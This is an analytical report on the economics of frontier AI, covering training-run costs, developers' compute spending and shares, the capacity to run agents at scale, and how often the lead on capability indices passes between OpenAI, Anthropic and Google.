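The best-known forecast of training costs comes from Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*. They collected 41 models released up to the end of 2023, each among the ten with the most training compute when it came out, and estimated what the final run cost. A developer keeps its chips after a run, so they charged the run only for the value the chips lost while it lasted:

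cost ≈ value of the chips at the start × years of use × 0.14 × ln 10

The 0.14 is the rate, in powers of ten per year, at which better chips reduce the value of old ones. This is a continuous decline of about 32% a year (0.14 × ln 10 ≈ 0.32), so using a $10,000 chip for three months adds about $800 to the cost of a run, before networking equipment and electricity.

By this method GPT-4 cost $40 million, and the cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Pricing the same runs at cloud rental rates roughly doubled the costs on average but gave a similar growth rate, 2.5-fold a year. If the trend continued from GPT-4's release in March 2023, the largest run would cost $40 million × 2.4^3.8, or about $1.1 billion, by the start of 2027. Cottier and colleagues concluded that only the best-funded organisations would be able to afford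 the largest models. They also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who expected a single run to cost close to a billion dollars as early as 2024.

OpenAI's final runs for all the models it released cost about $480 million in 2024, so Amodei's date was too early for OpenAI, at least. That total is close to the trend. At the rental prices Denain and Wu used, GPT-4 would cost about $80 million and a leading run at the start of 2025 a little above $400 million. The evidence for 2026 is indirect. If Anthropic spent between 10% and 23% of its $5.93 billion on final runs, they cost $0.6 billion to $1.3 billion in six months, spread over several models. Those figures make a single billion-dollar run by the start of 2027 plausible but don't confirm one.

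The forecast probably understated development costs beyond the final run. Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, while Denain and Wu's shares imply 4 to 10 times. The comparison isn't exact, because a company's research budget also covers work on later models, but staying at the leading edge requires paying for that work too.

### What the leaders spend now

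A November 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The company had spent $433 million in all of 2023. Its own accounts are consistent with this estimate. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that the company's spending over the first nine months of 2026 was $14.4 billion, or 329%, higher than a year earlier. Spending therefore rose from about $4.4 billion to $18.8 billion, and subtracting the first half of 2026 leaves $9.8 billion for the third quarter.

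Higher prices account for some of the increase. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but demand exceeded what it had booked, so it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Its computing power has therefore grown more slowly than its spending.

OpenAI's spending is harder to determine. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) mentions a commitment to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, an average of $12.5 billion a quarter. In the third quarter, OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of about $10.9 billion on revenue of about $10 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026). Its costs were therefore about $21 billion, a rough ceiling on its compute bill for the quarter. Epoch AI estimates that compute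 spending is growing 3-fold a year at OpenAI and 4-fold at Anthropic.

Both companies have promised or planned to spend far more. OpenAI told investors in February 2026 to expect about $600 billion of compute spending, and by July the figure was $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Anthropic has commitments of about $895 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within a year. Plans can change, and Anthropic can cancel some of its contracts, so these figures are weaker evidence than the money already spent.

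### The gap between leaders and followers

Epoch AI also compared Anthropic's 2025 spending with that of MiniMax and Z.ai. The amounts are in millions of dollars. The last two rows scale spending for the shorter periods up to a full year and divide Anthropic's spending by the result.

| | Anthropic | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | All of 2025 | First nine months | First six months |
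| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Research compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Inference compute | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Total compute, per year | 6,800 | 240 | 384 |
| Anthropic's bill as a multiple | | 28 | 18 |

For research compute alone the multiples are about 22 and 11, so "tenfold" is a cautious description of the gap. Anthropic's numbers come from press reports of its finances. The Wall Street Journal later put its 2025 compute spending at $7.3 billion, in a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, which would widen the gap slightly. MiniMax's research figure is almost identical to the one Denain and Wu give for a full twelve months, so its multiple could be higher too.

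Z.ai spent about as much in 2025 as Anthropic did in 2023, so it was roughly two years behind in spending. But its best models were only about half a year behind on most tests. Under the lag formula, a follower that spent 15 to 18 times less on final runs would be 13 or 14 months behind if both sides paid the same for computing and used the same methods. Distillation and borrowed methods are probably part of the reason the actual lag was shorter.

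Whether the gap is growing depends on the followers' budgets. To keep its 2025 ratio to Anthropic, a follower would have had to increase its spending about fourfold in 2026. Some signs suggest this would be hard. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined AI revenue, Epoch AI found in October 2026. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *Josh You*, Epoch AI's page on that analyst's work. OpenAI and Anthropic are increasing their spending faster than that, so other buyers as a group are probably losing ground. But that group includes every bank and university that buys a chip, and one determined follower could still keep pace. The measured lags show no clear widening, which suggests that a few followers have stayed close enough in spending to keep up.

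### Whether being first takes the most compute

According to the argument from cost, only a few projects can be first to a new level of capability, because getting there first takes about as much compute as anybody has, and only a few developers can raise the money for that much. The argument depends on the leaders' spending being a fair measure of what the new level requires, which would mean that cheaper attempts will fail.

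Taken literally, the claim that a developer needs the most compute to lead is false. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI may have had slightly more compute than Google DeepMind at the end of 2025, and that Anthropic was "almost certainly well behind OpenAI". Yet Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was the best model on Raschka's index in early December 2026. Timing explains part of this, because Anthropic presumably trained its late-2026 models on the capacity it had in 2026. Its spending that year was much closer to OpenAI's, though it was still not the biggest spender.

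The weaker assumption that the leader needs one of the largest budgets has held up better. All of these companies, along with Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), are on Epoch AI's list of the five developers with the most compute in late 2025. Open-weight developers with much smaller budgets have matched older levels of performance many times but have not topped a broad index. Compute explained most of the performance of the best models in the data that Mertens and colleagues collected. Within the group of five, differences in method seem able to outweigh a moderate difference in compute, but nobody has yet shown that they can outweigh a twentyfold one.

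Causation could also run the other way, if the company with the best model wins the customers and then buys the most compute. Anthropic's revenue jumped before its spending peaked, but it orders most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it committed to much of its 2026 compute before the jump. Investors may still have funded those commitments because its earlier models were good, and if so, its compute is partly a result of having led.

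### Who can raise the money

The leading companies have raised capital easily. In November 2025, when Anthropic's annualised revenue was under $9 billion, it announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind that plan. Of this, $34.5 billion is for more than a gigawatt of TPUs, Google's AI chips. A company created for the deal borrows the money, buys the TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments go to the lenders.

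The chip company Broadcom, which benefits when Anthropic installs more TPUs, has agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stops paying. The largest group of protected lenders accepts 5.75% interest, while lenders of the remaining $4.5 billion, who are unprotected and repaid last, receive 8.5%. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres, and Google supports the rent in a similar way. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to immediately limit the growth of leading developers' compute.

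By 30 June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion from investors and still held about $132 billion, according to thezvi. In November, its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) proposed selling 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise between $56 billion and $63 billion before fees.

None of this shows that a newcomer could do the same. Broadcom and Google guarantee a customer that fills data centres by the gigawatt, and few companies can make that promise. OpenAI and Anthropic took over 60% of the venture capital committed to American start-ups in the first half of 2026, according to PitchBook figures in Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital*. This doesn't prove that others couldn't raise money, since investors may have preferred the leaders, but a start-up looking for $10 billion is in much the same position either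 way.

Competing at the leading edge has become far more expensive. In 2023 Anthropic could be a serious contender on $433 million a year, and by late 2026 it was spending more than that every week. A newcomer could reduce the initial cost by renting machines. The hardware used to train GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy but lost only $40 million of its value during the run. But the owners of the machines want years of guaranteed rent, so a newcomer must still commit large sums. SpaceXAI started in 2023 and got into the top five with Elon Musk's money and reputation behind it. Governments and other very large companies could presumably follow, but even the richest companies are stretched. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was about to exceed the cash their operations bring in.

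By Forethought's reasoning, the number of leading developers the market can pay for is roughly its revenue divided by the cost of training. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of $105 billion by August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). If two-thirds of Anthropic's $40 billion annual compute bill is for research, one leading developer's research compute costs about $26 billion a year. The two companies' revenue would cover that four times, before paying for staff and serving customers. China's six leading AI companies together have about a tenth of that revenue, which is too little to pay for one developer's research compute.

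OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue grew 3.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026, faster than either company's compute spending has been growing. If that continued, the market would have room for more leading developers, as long as the new ones could win customers.

Funding could also slow. An Axios writer thinks investors may lose patience if cheap open-weight models such as Kimi K3 cut into the leaders' sales. He admits he warned in early 2025 that DeepSeek could be an "extinction-level event" for the venture firms that had bet everything on the leaders, whose revenue then grew massively. So far, short periods of exclusivity have been enough to keep customers paying. If that changed, the leaders would have to slow down, and followers would be closer to them without having improved.

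### What the leaders need and what they choose

The leaders spend more than a new level of capability requires. Up to a third of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026 served customers, including those who didn't pay, and an unknown part of the rest ran Claude for its own staff. Anthropic also paid a high price for the $5 billion of short-term capacity because it needed it quickly. Several leaders probably also run many of the same experiments in secret, and a single project with all their results could skip the duplicates.

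The companies' spending also doesn't show how much they would have liked to spend. Anthropic told investors that demand had consistently exceeded its available compute, while it held $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. Presumably the supply of chips and data centres limited its spending in 2026 more than its view of how much research a new model needs.

How much a developer must spend to be first also depends on its rivals. Suppose a new level takes $5 billion of research compute, and three companies each spend $15 billion a year. Each gets there in about four months. If all three cut their spending to $5 billion a year, each would need a year, and they would still be in front. A fourth company spending $1 billion a year would need five years in either case. The three leaders could all agree to spend less, but none could cut its spending alone without falling behind. Anthropic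 seems to see its position this way. According to thezvi's reading of the filing, it plans to use AI to improve AI and expects to lose to its rivals if that fails.

Much of the leaders' spending is optional, but this hardly affects the claim that only a few projects will reach new capabilities first. A competitor that wants to be first has to outspend the leaders, including their optional spending, unless it has a much better method. A follower that only wants to reach the same level later can spend much less by skipping most of the optional part.

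### Fixed and moving thresholds

Any fixed amount of training compute becomes common over time. GPT-4 was among the most expensive models ever trained in 2023, and by mid-2025 developers had trained over 30 models at its scale, by Epoch AI's count. Better chips had made each calculation cheaper, and budgets had grown. At the 49% annual improvement in performance per dollar that Epoch AI measured for 2023 to 2025, the cost of training GPT-4 would have fallen from $40 million to about $16 million by mid-2025. The trend of 2.4-fold annual growth would meanwhile have raised the cost of a leading run to almost $290 million, about 18 times as much.

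The 30 are models, and one company can train several, so that figure overstates the number of projects. Still, it is enough to refute the idea that training at a particular scale stays limited to a few.

A threshold that moves with the leader has the opposite problem. The top ten models by training compute will always number ten, so a small number of developers among them is not evidence of concentration. A more informative measure is how many developers have budgets within, say, a factor of three of the largest. The best available answer is the five on Epoch AI's list, although its estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta are very uncertain because both companies also use their chips for other products.

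### What costs can show about each claim

The spending figures support a fairly modest form of the origination claim, in which a handful of developers with very large budgets, perhaps five, are likely to produce the next new level of capability. They don't support narrowing the list to one or two. A much cheaper method, a government willing to pay, or a loss of confidence among investors could each change the list. The main weakness in the evidence is that the claim hasn't been tested. Few developers with small budgets have tried to be first at everything, which partly explains why they haven't been.

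The same figures don't test the exclusivity claim, because they measure what it costs to reach a level of capability first. Exclusivity depends on what it costs to reach that level second and on whether anybody publishes the result. For example, Anthropic's accounts on the day it finished a model would be the same whether the weights leaked the next morning or stayed secret for ten years.

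## Who has the computers to run advanced models at scale

Once a model's weights are public, anyone can download them, but every running copy uses expensive chips and electricity. So even if the claim that only a few actors would have advanced AI is false, it can still be true that only a few can run it in very large quantities.

The scale claim should be tested separately, by counting the actors that control at least a given amount of computing power. The claim holds for that amount if there are fewer than about ten such actors and fails if there are hundreds. The result depends on the amount chosen and on whether "control" means owning the chips or renting them.

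### What a trillion-parameter model needs

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, the open-weight model that matched GPT-5's score in April 2026, has about a trillion parameters. It uses only about 32 billion of them for each word, but the set can change from word to word, so a fast service keeps them all in the chips' memory. At one byte each, they take up about a terabyte. Nvidia's B300 chip has about 288 gigabytes of memory and the older H200 about 141, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, so holding the parameters takes four B300s or eight H200s. Compressing them to half a byte each halves the number of chips needed, sometimes with a small loss in quality.

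The machine also needs memory for the task the model is working on. An agent is a model that runs continuously on a task, using tools and going back over what it has already done. More than 85% of the tokens that agents process on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, are text the model has already seen, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. Reusing that text takes little computation, but the machine must keep the model's earlier calculations on it in memory for each agent.

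The table shows how many agents fit beside a one-terabyte model if each agent's notes take 10 gigabytes, an illustrative figure, and memory is the only limit.

| Machine | Total memory | Left after the weights | Agents | Agents per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 B300s | 1,152 GB | 152 GB | 15 | 4 |
| 8 B300s | 2,304 GB | 1,304 GB | 130 | 16 |
| A rack of 72 B300s | 20,736 GB | 19,736 GB | 1,973 | 27 |

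All the agents on a machine share one copy of the weights, so a large machine can run far more agents per chip. An operator with one full rack already has most of that advantage. Beyond that, running more agents takes proportionally more racks, and a million agents would need about 500 racks, or 36,500 chips. Limits on processing speed would reduce the number of agents each machine could run, especially for the rack.

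A university can therefore run a trillion-parameter model, but it can't run a million agents on one. Individuals can run smaller models on cheaper hardware. In Epoch AI's August 2025 analysis, Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card that cost under $2,500, could run models 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. Those models have at most about 40 billion parameters. Small models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks, so the lag in practice may be longer.

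Kimi K2.6 would need 16 gaming cards even at half a byte per parameter. One gaming card can provide last year's capabilities to one or a few users. That matters a lot for the claim that only a few projects would have such capabilities, but very little for the claim that only a few could run them at scale.

### A unit for counting chips

Companies use many kinds of chip, so researchers convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match their computing power. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit calculations per second by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

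The unit is a weaker guide to how many agents a chip can run, because it ignores memory. Epoch AI has a second index that does account for memory, by modeling a chip that serves agents with 262,000 tokens of stored context each. By that index, Nvidia's GB300, which pairs a B300 with another processor, does the work of eight H200s, a much larger advantage than it has in peak computing power. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in the year ending in mid-2026, while its peak computing power grew 2.6-fold.

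Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the family that includes the B300, made up half of all peak computing power by then but about 73% of the capacity for agents, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Shares in H100-equivalents may therefore understate the position of companies with the newest chips. OpenAI is probably one of these companies, since Epoch AI estimates that Blackwell chips provided most of its computing power by the end of 2025. But the index is a calculation of theoretical performance, and when Epoch AI checked it with Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered about half the predicted output.

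### Shares at the end of 2025

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15% to 20%. The five developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the total between them. These shares include research, training and inference, and leave out gaming cards.

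OpenAI's share is the easiest to estimate because the company disclosed the power capacity of its data centres, 1.9 gigawatts, which converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. The world total is harder to estimate because buyers need time to install what they buy. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six.

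In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates for each of the five developers. The last two columns of the table show the median estimate for each developer as a share of each version of the world total.

| Developer | Median, in thousands of H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Share of 16 million | Share of 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 | 1,251 to 2,185 | 11% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 1,008 to 2,549 | 10% | 13% |
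| Anthropic | 1,190 | 842 to 1,717 | 7% | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996 | 606 to 1,638 | 6% | 8% |
| SpaceXAI | 615 | 551 to 700 | 4% | 5% |
| All five | 6,127 | | 38% | 51% |

"Less than half" is a reasonable best guess, but it assumes the computers were installed quickly. With a six-month delay, the five developers had about half of the total, and OpenAI and Anthropic had 24%, slightly above Epoch AI's range. Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, which could add up to five percentage points but would still leave the two companies with less than a third.

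Google assigns about half of its AI computing to its cloud business, and both Google and Meta run large recommender systems, which choose the posts and adverts people see, so the figures for their laboratories are the least certain. Elsewhere, chips run smaller developers' models, open-weight models, image generators, and software for biology and robotics. So a good part of the computing power outside the leading laboratories isn't currently running advanced general-purpose AI, although its owners could switch it to that use.

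### Owners and renters

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the hardware they use from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. They decide which models to run and what those models do, but the cloud companies choose their customers and still have the chips when a contract ends.

Ownership is much more concentrated than use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter. Epoch AI does not fully break down the rest and assigns a significant minority of the total to "Other" owners, so the number of medium-sized owners is unknown.

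A single contract can greatly change developers' shares of the computing power in use. In spring 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of the Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceXAI for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents, roughly half of SpaceXAI's total at the end of 2025. A developer with enough money can therefore get a lot of computing power without building anything, if an owner agrees to rent it out.

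The chips are also concentrated geographically. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026) puts China's investment in AI infrastructure at 15% to 20% of the American level.

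China can't easily close the gap by buying more chips, because advanced chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is in short supply. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took more than 90% of this memory by value in 2025, and expects the shortage to last through 2027. American export controls have also effectively closed the Chinese market. Chinese companies can rent chips abroad, which figures by country don't capture.

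### Whether two companies could take most of it

Epoch AI worked out what would happen if OpenAI and Anthropic kept growing faster than everyone else. Suppose they start with 20% of the world total, their computing power quadruples every year, and the world's triples. Their share is then multiplied by 4/3 each year:

share after *t* years = 20% × (4/3)^*t*

The share would double from 20% to 40% in ln 2 / ln(4/3) ≈ 2.4 years and reach 84% after five. Epoch AI rounds these figures to 2.5 years and about 80%. Everyone else's computing power would still grow almost 50-fold over those five years.

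The result changes a lot with the world's growth rate, because only the difference between the two rates matters. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that world capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Over the year to mid-2026, it grew 2.6-fold.

| World growth per year | Time for the two companies to reach 40% | Time to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|
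| 3.3-fold | 3.6 years | 7.2 years |
| 3-fold | 2.4 years | 4.8 years |
| 2.6-fold | 1.6 years | 3.2 years |

If the two companies quadrupled their computing power in 2026 and the world total kept growing at its most recent rate, their share would have risen from 18% at the end of 2025 to about 28% at the end of 2026. Nobody has published a measured share for that date.

The fourfold growth may not last. OpenAI's record covers only two years, and its plans imply a slowdown. It forecast a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, up from 1.9 two years earlier, its electrical power would grow 2.5-fold a year. With more efficient chips, its computing power would grow roughly 3.3-fold a year, not much faster than the world total. Other buyers have reserved much of the capacity through long contracts, and Google, Meta and the companies that host open-weight models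 are competing for the rest.

Once two companies use most of the world's chips, they can grow only as fast as the industry makes new ones, whatever contracts they sign. To keep growing fourfold a year, they would need total investment in AI infrastructure to more than double annually, from about $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth. Slower growth could still leave the two companies with a very large share, so this limit is a reason to doubt the 80% figure but not much of a reason to expect their share to fall.

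### How many agents the chips could run

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate how many agents the hardware built from 2025 through 2027 could support. They start from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the scarcest component, work out how many Nvidia GB300 chips it could supply, and multiply by the number of agents each chip can run. According to Epoch AI's summary, the hardware could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once with the most capable models. With DeepSeek's more efficient open-weight V4 Pro, it could run about 1.9 billion.

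An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, as much as 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks. The agents running the most capable models would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees, and the DeepSeek agents would work as many hours as 8 billion. The United States has an estimated 100 million knowledge workers. These comparisons cover hours only, not the quality of the work. In October 2025, Epoch AI made a similar calculation for OpenAI alone and got about 7 million workers. It warned that this didn't mean 7 million people would lose their jobs, since AI couldn't do all their tasks.

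The estimates are closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because some of the chips will train models or recommend videos, and building data centres could take longer than making the chips.

They still help with the scale claim because they convert shares of chips into numbers of agents. A developer with 15% of this hardware could run 5 million to 26 million agents on the best models. An actor with 0.1% could run 33,000 to 171,000 if it had the same models, so the developer would have 150 times as many. If the small actor ran V4 Pro instead, it would have 1.9 million agents, and the developer's advantage in numbers would shrink to between 3 to 1 and 14 to 1. The small actor's agents would be less capable, especially at long tasks, and the developer could restore the original ratio by running efficient models too. But for work that an efficient model does well enough, an actor with a thousandth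 of the world's chips would have a very large workforce.

Nobody knows whether enough customers will want so many agents. Li and Bye calculate that the leading developers' revenue will reach roughly $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027 if it keeps growing fivefold a year. But if a fifth of the computing power served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion. Prices may well fall, which would reduce that figure. If supply exceeds demand, chips will become cheap to rent and more actors will be able to run AI at scale. If the shortage continues, the chips will go to the highest bidders, which favours the companies with the most revenue.

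### Who earns the revenue that pays for chips

Revenue is split even more unevenly than computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about ten times as much as China's six leading AI companies, whose combined revenue was running at about $11 billion a year in September 2026. *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%* (张) breaks down Epoch AI's estimates by company: ByteDance about $4 billion, Alibaba $2.4 billion, Z.ai $1.8 billion, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek about $1 billion each, and MiniMax $0.8 billion. The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mostly cover models sold through their cloud services, so their full AI revenue is probably higher.

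These companies' models can be widely used even when the companies earn little from them, because once a model's weights are public, other companies can sell access to it, and they do so quickly. Z.ai began selling GLM-5.3 Flash on OpenRouter on 26 August 2026 and published its weights the same day. Within a day, 12 other companies were offering it, and by 15 September there were 26, eight of them cheaper than Z.ai. Z.ai's share of the model's usage fell from 88% to 22% in 20 days, while total usage grew. DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models.

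Open-weight models account for more than 70% of all tokens on OpenRouter, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli yapay zekâlar kullanımda zirvedeler ama gelir üretmekte zorlanıyorlar*. This figure overstates their share of the whole market, because OpenRouter attracts customers who shop around, while large businesses often buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

The 26 hosts are good evidence that many companies can run a recent model for paying customers, but weaker evidence that many can do so at very large scale, because a host can rent its chips, quite possibly from one of the five big owners. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 requires companies that sell access to models and have more than $20 million in annual revenue to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot AI. According to 张, who cites Reuters, Moonshot AI is seeking up to 30% of the revenue from K3 services on Microsoft's, Amazon's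 and Google's clouds. It thus plans to make money from K3 at scale partly through the companies that own the most computing power.

### How many actors pass the test

If running advanced models at scale takes 10,000 H100-equivalents, the claim that only a few projects can do it is almost certainly false. There were about 10 million H100-equivalents outside the five leading developers at the end of 2025, enough for a thousand fleets of that size. The actual number of such fleets is unknown, but hundreds of companies, universities and governments could plausibly rent one.

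The claim holds at a million H100-equivalents, since fewer than ten companies had that much computing power at the end of 2025. Among AI developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had probably passed a million, and Meta's laboratory was right at it. Counted by the computers they own, Google and Meta were easily past it, and Microsoft and Amazon almost certainly were too. China as a whole had about 2 million, if its 10% share applies to the 20 million sold by then, so at most one or two Chinese companies could have qualified. A million H100-equivalents was 6% of the computing power in operation at the end of 2025, but it would be only about 0.2% if the total tripled each year for three more years, so far more companies could then reach it.

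Most computing power was outside the leading developers' laboratories, and Amazon and Microsoft own enough of it to run AI in the same quantities as OpenAI. The usual claim that only the leading developers can run advanced models at scale is therefore wrong, or at least badly incomplete. Before open weights, a company that owned the computers but had no leading model needed a leading developer's permission to run one. Now it can download a model that is a few months behind and run it on as many chips as it is willing to take away from its customers.

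## How many developers share the lead and whether it is widening

The origination claim is about the developers that reach a new level of capability first. A cloud company that runs a lot of AI using a downloaded, months-old model is not one of them. The number of leading developers can be anywhere from two to ten, depending on whether one counts those that have set a record, those within a few months of the record, or those with about as much computing power as the largest.

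The table applies all three definitions to ten developers. Records are those set on the ECI since GPT-4 came out in March 2023. Scores are each developer's best in Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 162.5 points. The table converts points into months at the pace the best models have gained since September 2024, about 14 points a year. Computing power is the median estimate for December 2025, as a share of OpenAI's.

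| Developer | Records up to 11 November 2026 | Best score, 1 September 2026 | Months behind | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 | 162.5 | 0 | 68% |
| OpenAI | 14 | 161.7 | 0.7 | 100% |
| Moonshot AI | 0 | 157.3 | 4.4 | no estimate |
| Google | 2 | 157.1 | 4.6 | 91% |
| Alibaba | 0 | 156.4 | 5.2 | no estimate |
| SpaceXAI | 0 | 156.2 | 5.4 | 35% |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 155.2 | 6.3 | no estimate |
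| Meta | 0 | 155.2 | 6.3 | 57% |
| Z.ai | 0 | 152.0 | 9.0 | no estimate |
| Thinking Machines | 0 | 150.2 | 10.6 | no estimate |

Only three developers have set a record. Of the ten developers compared, two were within three months of the record, six within six months, eight within seven, and all ten within a year. The difference between six and eight developers is mostly noise, because the uncertainty in a score like Kimi K3's is about 2.5 points either way, or two months. Z.ai's score is for GLM-5.2 because the data don't include GLM-5.3.

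Three developers, including OpenAI, had at least two-thirds of OpenAI's computing power. Four had at least half, and five had at least a third. These are Epoch AI's estimates for five companies it chose to track, so the list may be missing a Chinese developer. The estimates also include chips used to serve customers. OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between research and inference in 2025, and a rival with fewer customers could put a larger share of a smaller total into research.

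The definitions identify different companies as leaders. Google had set two records and had nearly as much computing power as OpenAI, but in September its best released model scored slightly below an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. SpaceXAI and Meta had far more chips than most developers but had set no records. The claim that "a few" companies lead is therefore unclear unless it specifies whether it means the two or three that set records or the eight or so close behind them. The smaller group is the better guide to who will be first, but the larger group matters more to whether the field can pause without losing its lead.

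### How often the lead changes

GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from Claude 3 Opus to June 2026, with a median of about seven weeks in the lead. None of them led for as long as 100 days.

The index ranks models, not companies, so a new top model does not always mean that another company has taken the lead. In the September data, the top model changed 17 times, but the lead passed between companies only nine times. In the other eight changes, OpenAI replaced one of its own models. From GPT-4's release to June 2026, OpenAI had the top-scoring model on about 86% of days, Anthropic on 10% and Google on 3%. Short tenures reflect both close competition and OpenAI's frequent releases.

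Seen that way, OpenAI looks more dominant than the 17 changes suggest. But its margins were mostly small, and rivals closed them every time. The next table shows how far selected record-setting models led the best model from any other company at release.

| Model | Released | Points ahead | Months at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
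| o1 | December 2024 | 7.5 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 5.8 | 5.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about 3 | about 3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | about 5 | about 4 |

The biggest margin in the table came with the first reasoning models, and Google had closed it by March 2025. A single dominant project, as Bostrom imagined it, would need a lead that others couldn't close. GPT-4 came closest, with a lead of almost a year, but Anthropic caught up. Since then, no margin has amounted to more than about half a year, and the margins have shown no steady trend up or down.

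The lead has kept changing hands. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 166 at the start of September, GPT-6 Astra passed it within days with 169, and Fable 5.2 reached 174 on 9 November. The top model has now changed at least 20 times since GPT-4, and 11 of those changes were between companies. OpenAI and Google released GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon about a week after Fable 5.2's record, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), but Fable 5.2 was still first on Raschka's index on 3 December.

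Some of these changes may not be real, because Epoch AI counts any higher score as a new leader, however small the difference. GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.3 points ahead of Claude Fable 5 in an earlier edition of the scores and 0.8 points behind it in the September edition. A new scoring method estimates the probability that one model is better than another. Bogaart and colleagues report a 72% chance that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance that it is more capable than Fable 5.1. The uncertainty affects which company was ahead in a given month much more than the finding that it was always one of the same three.

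The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index also has the same three companies in the lead, but in a different order. OpenAI and Anthropic were ahead on it for most of the year. At the end of October, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place with 59 points, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57 for GPT-6 Astra, according to PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 took the lead about two weeks later with 65.

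### Who has joined and who has dropped out

Meta, SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers have come close to the small leading group at different times, but none of them has set a record. The group is therefore hard to enter but not closed.

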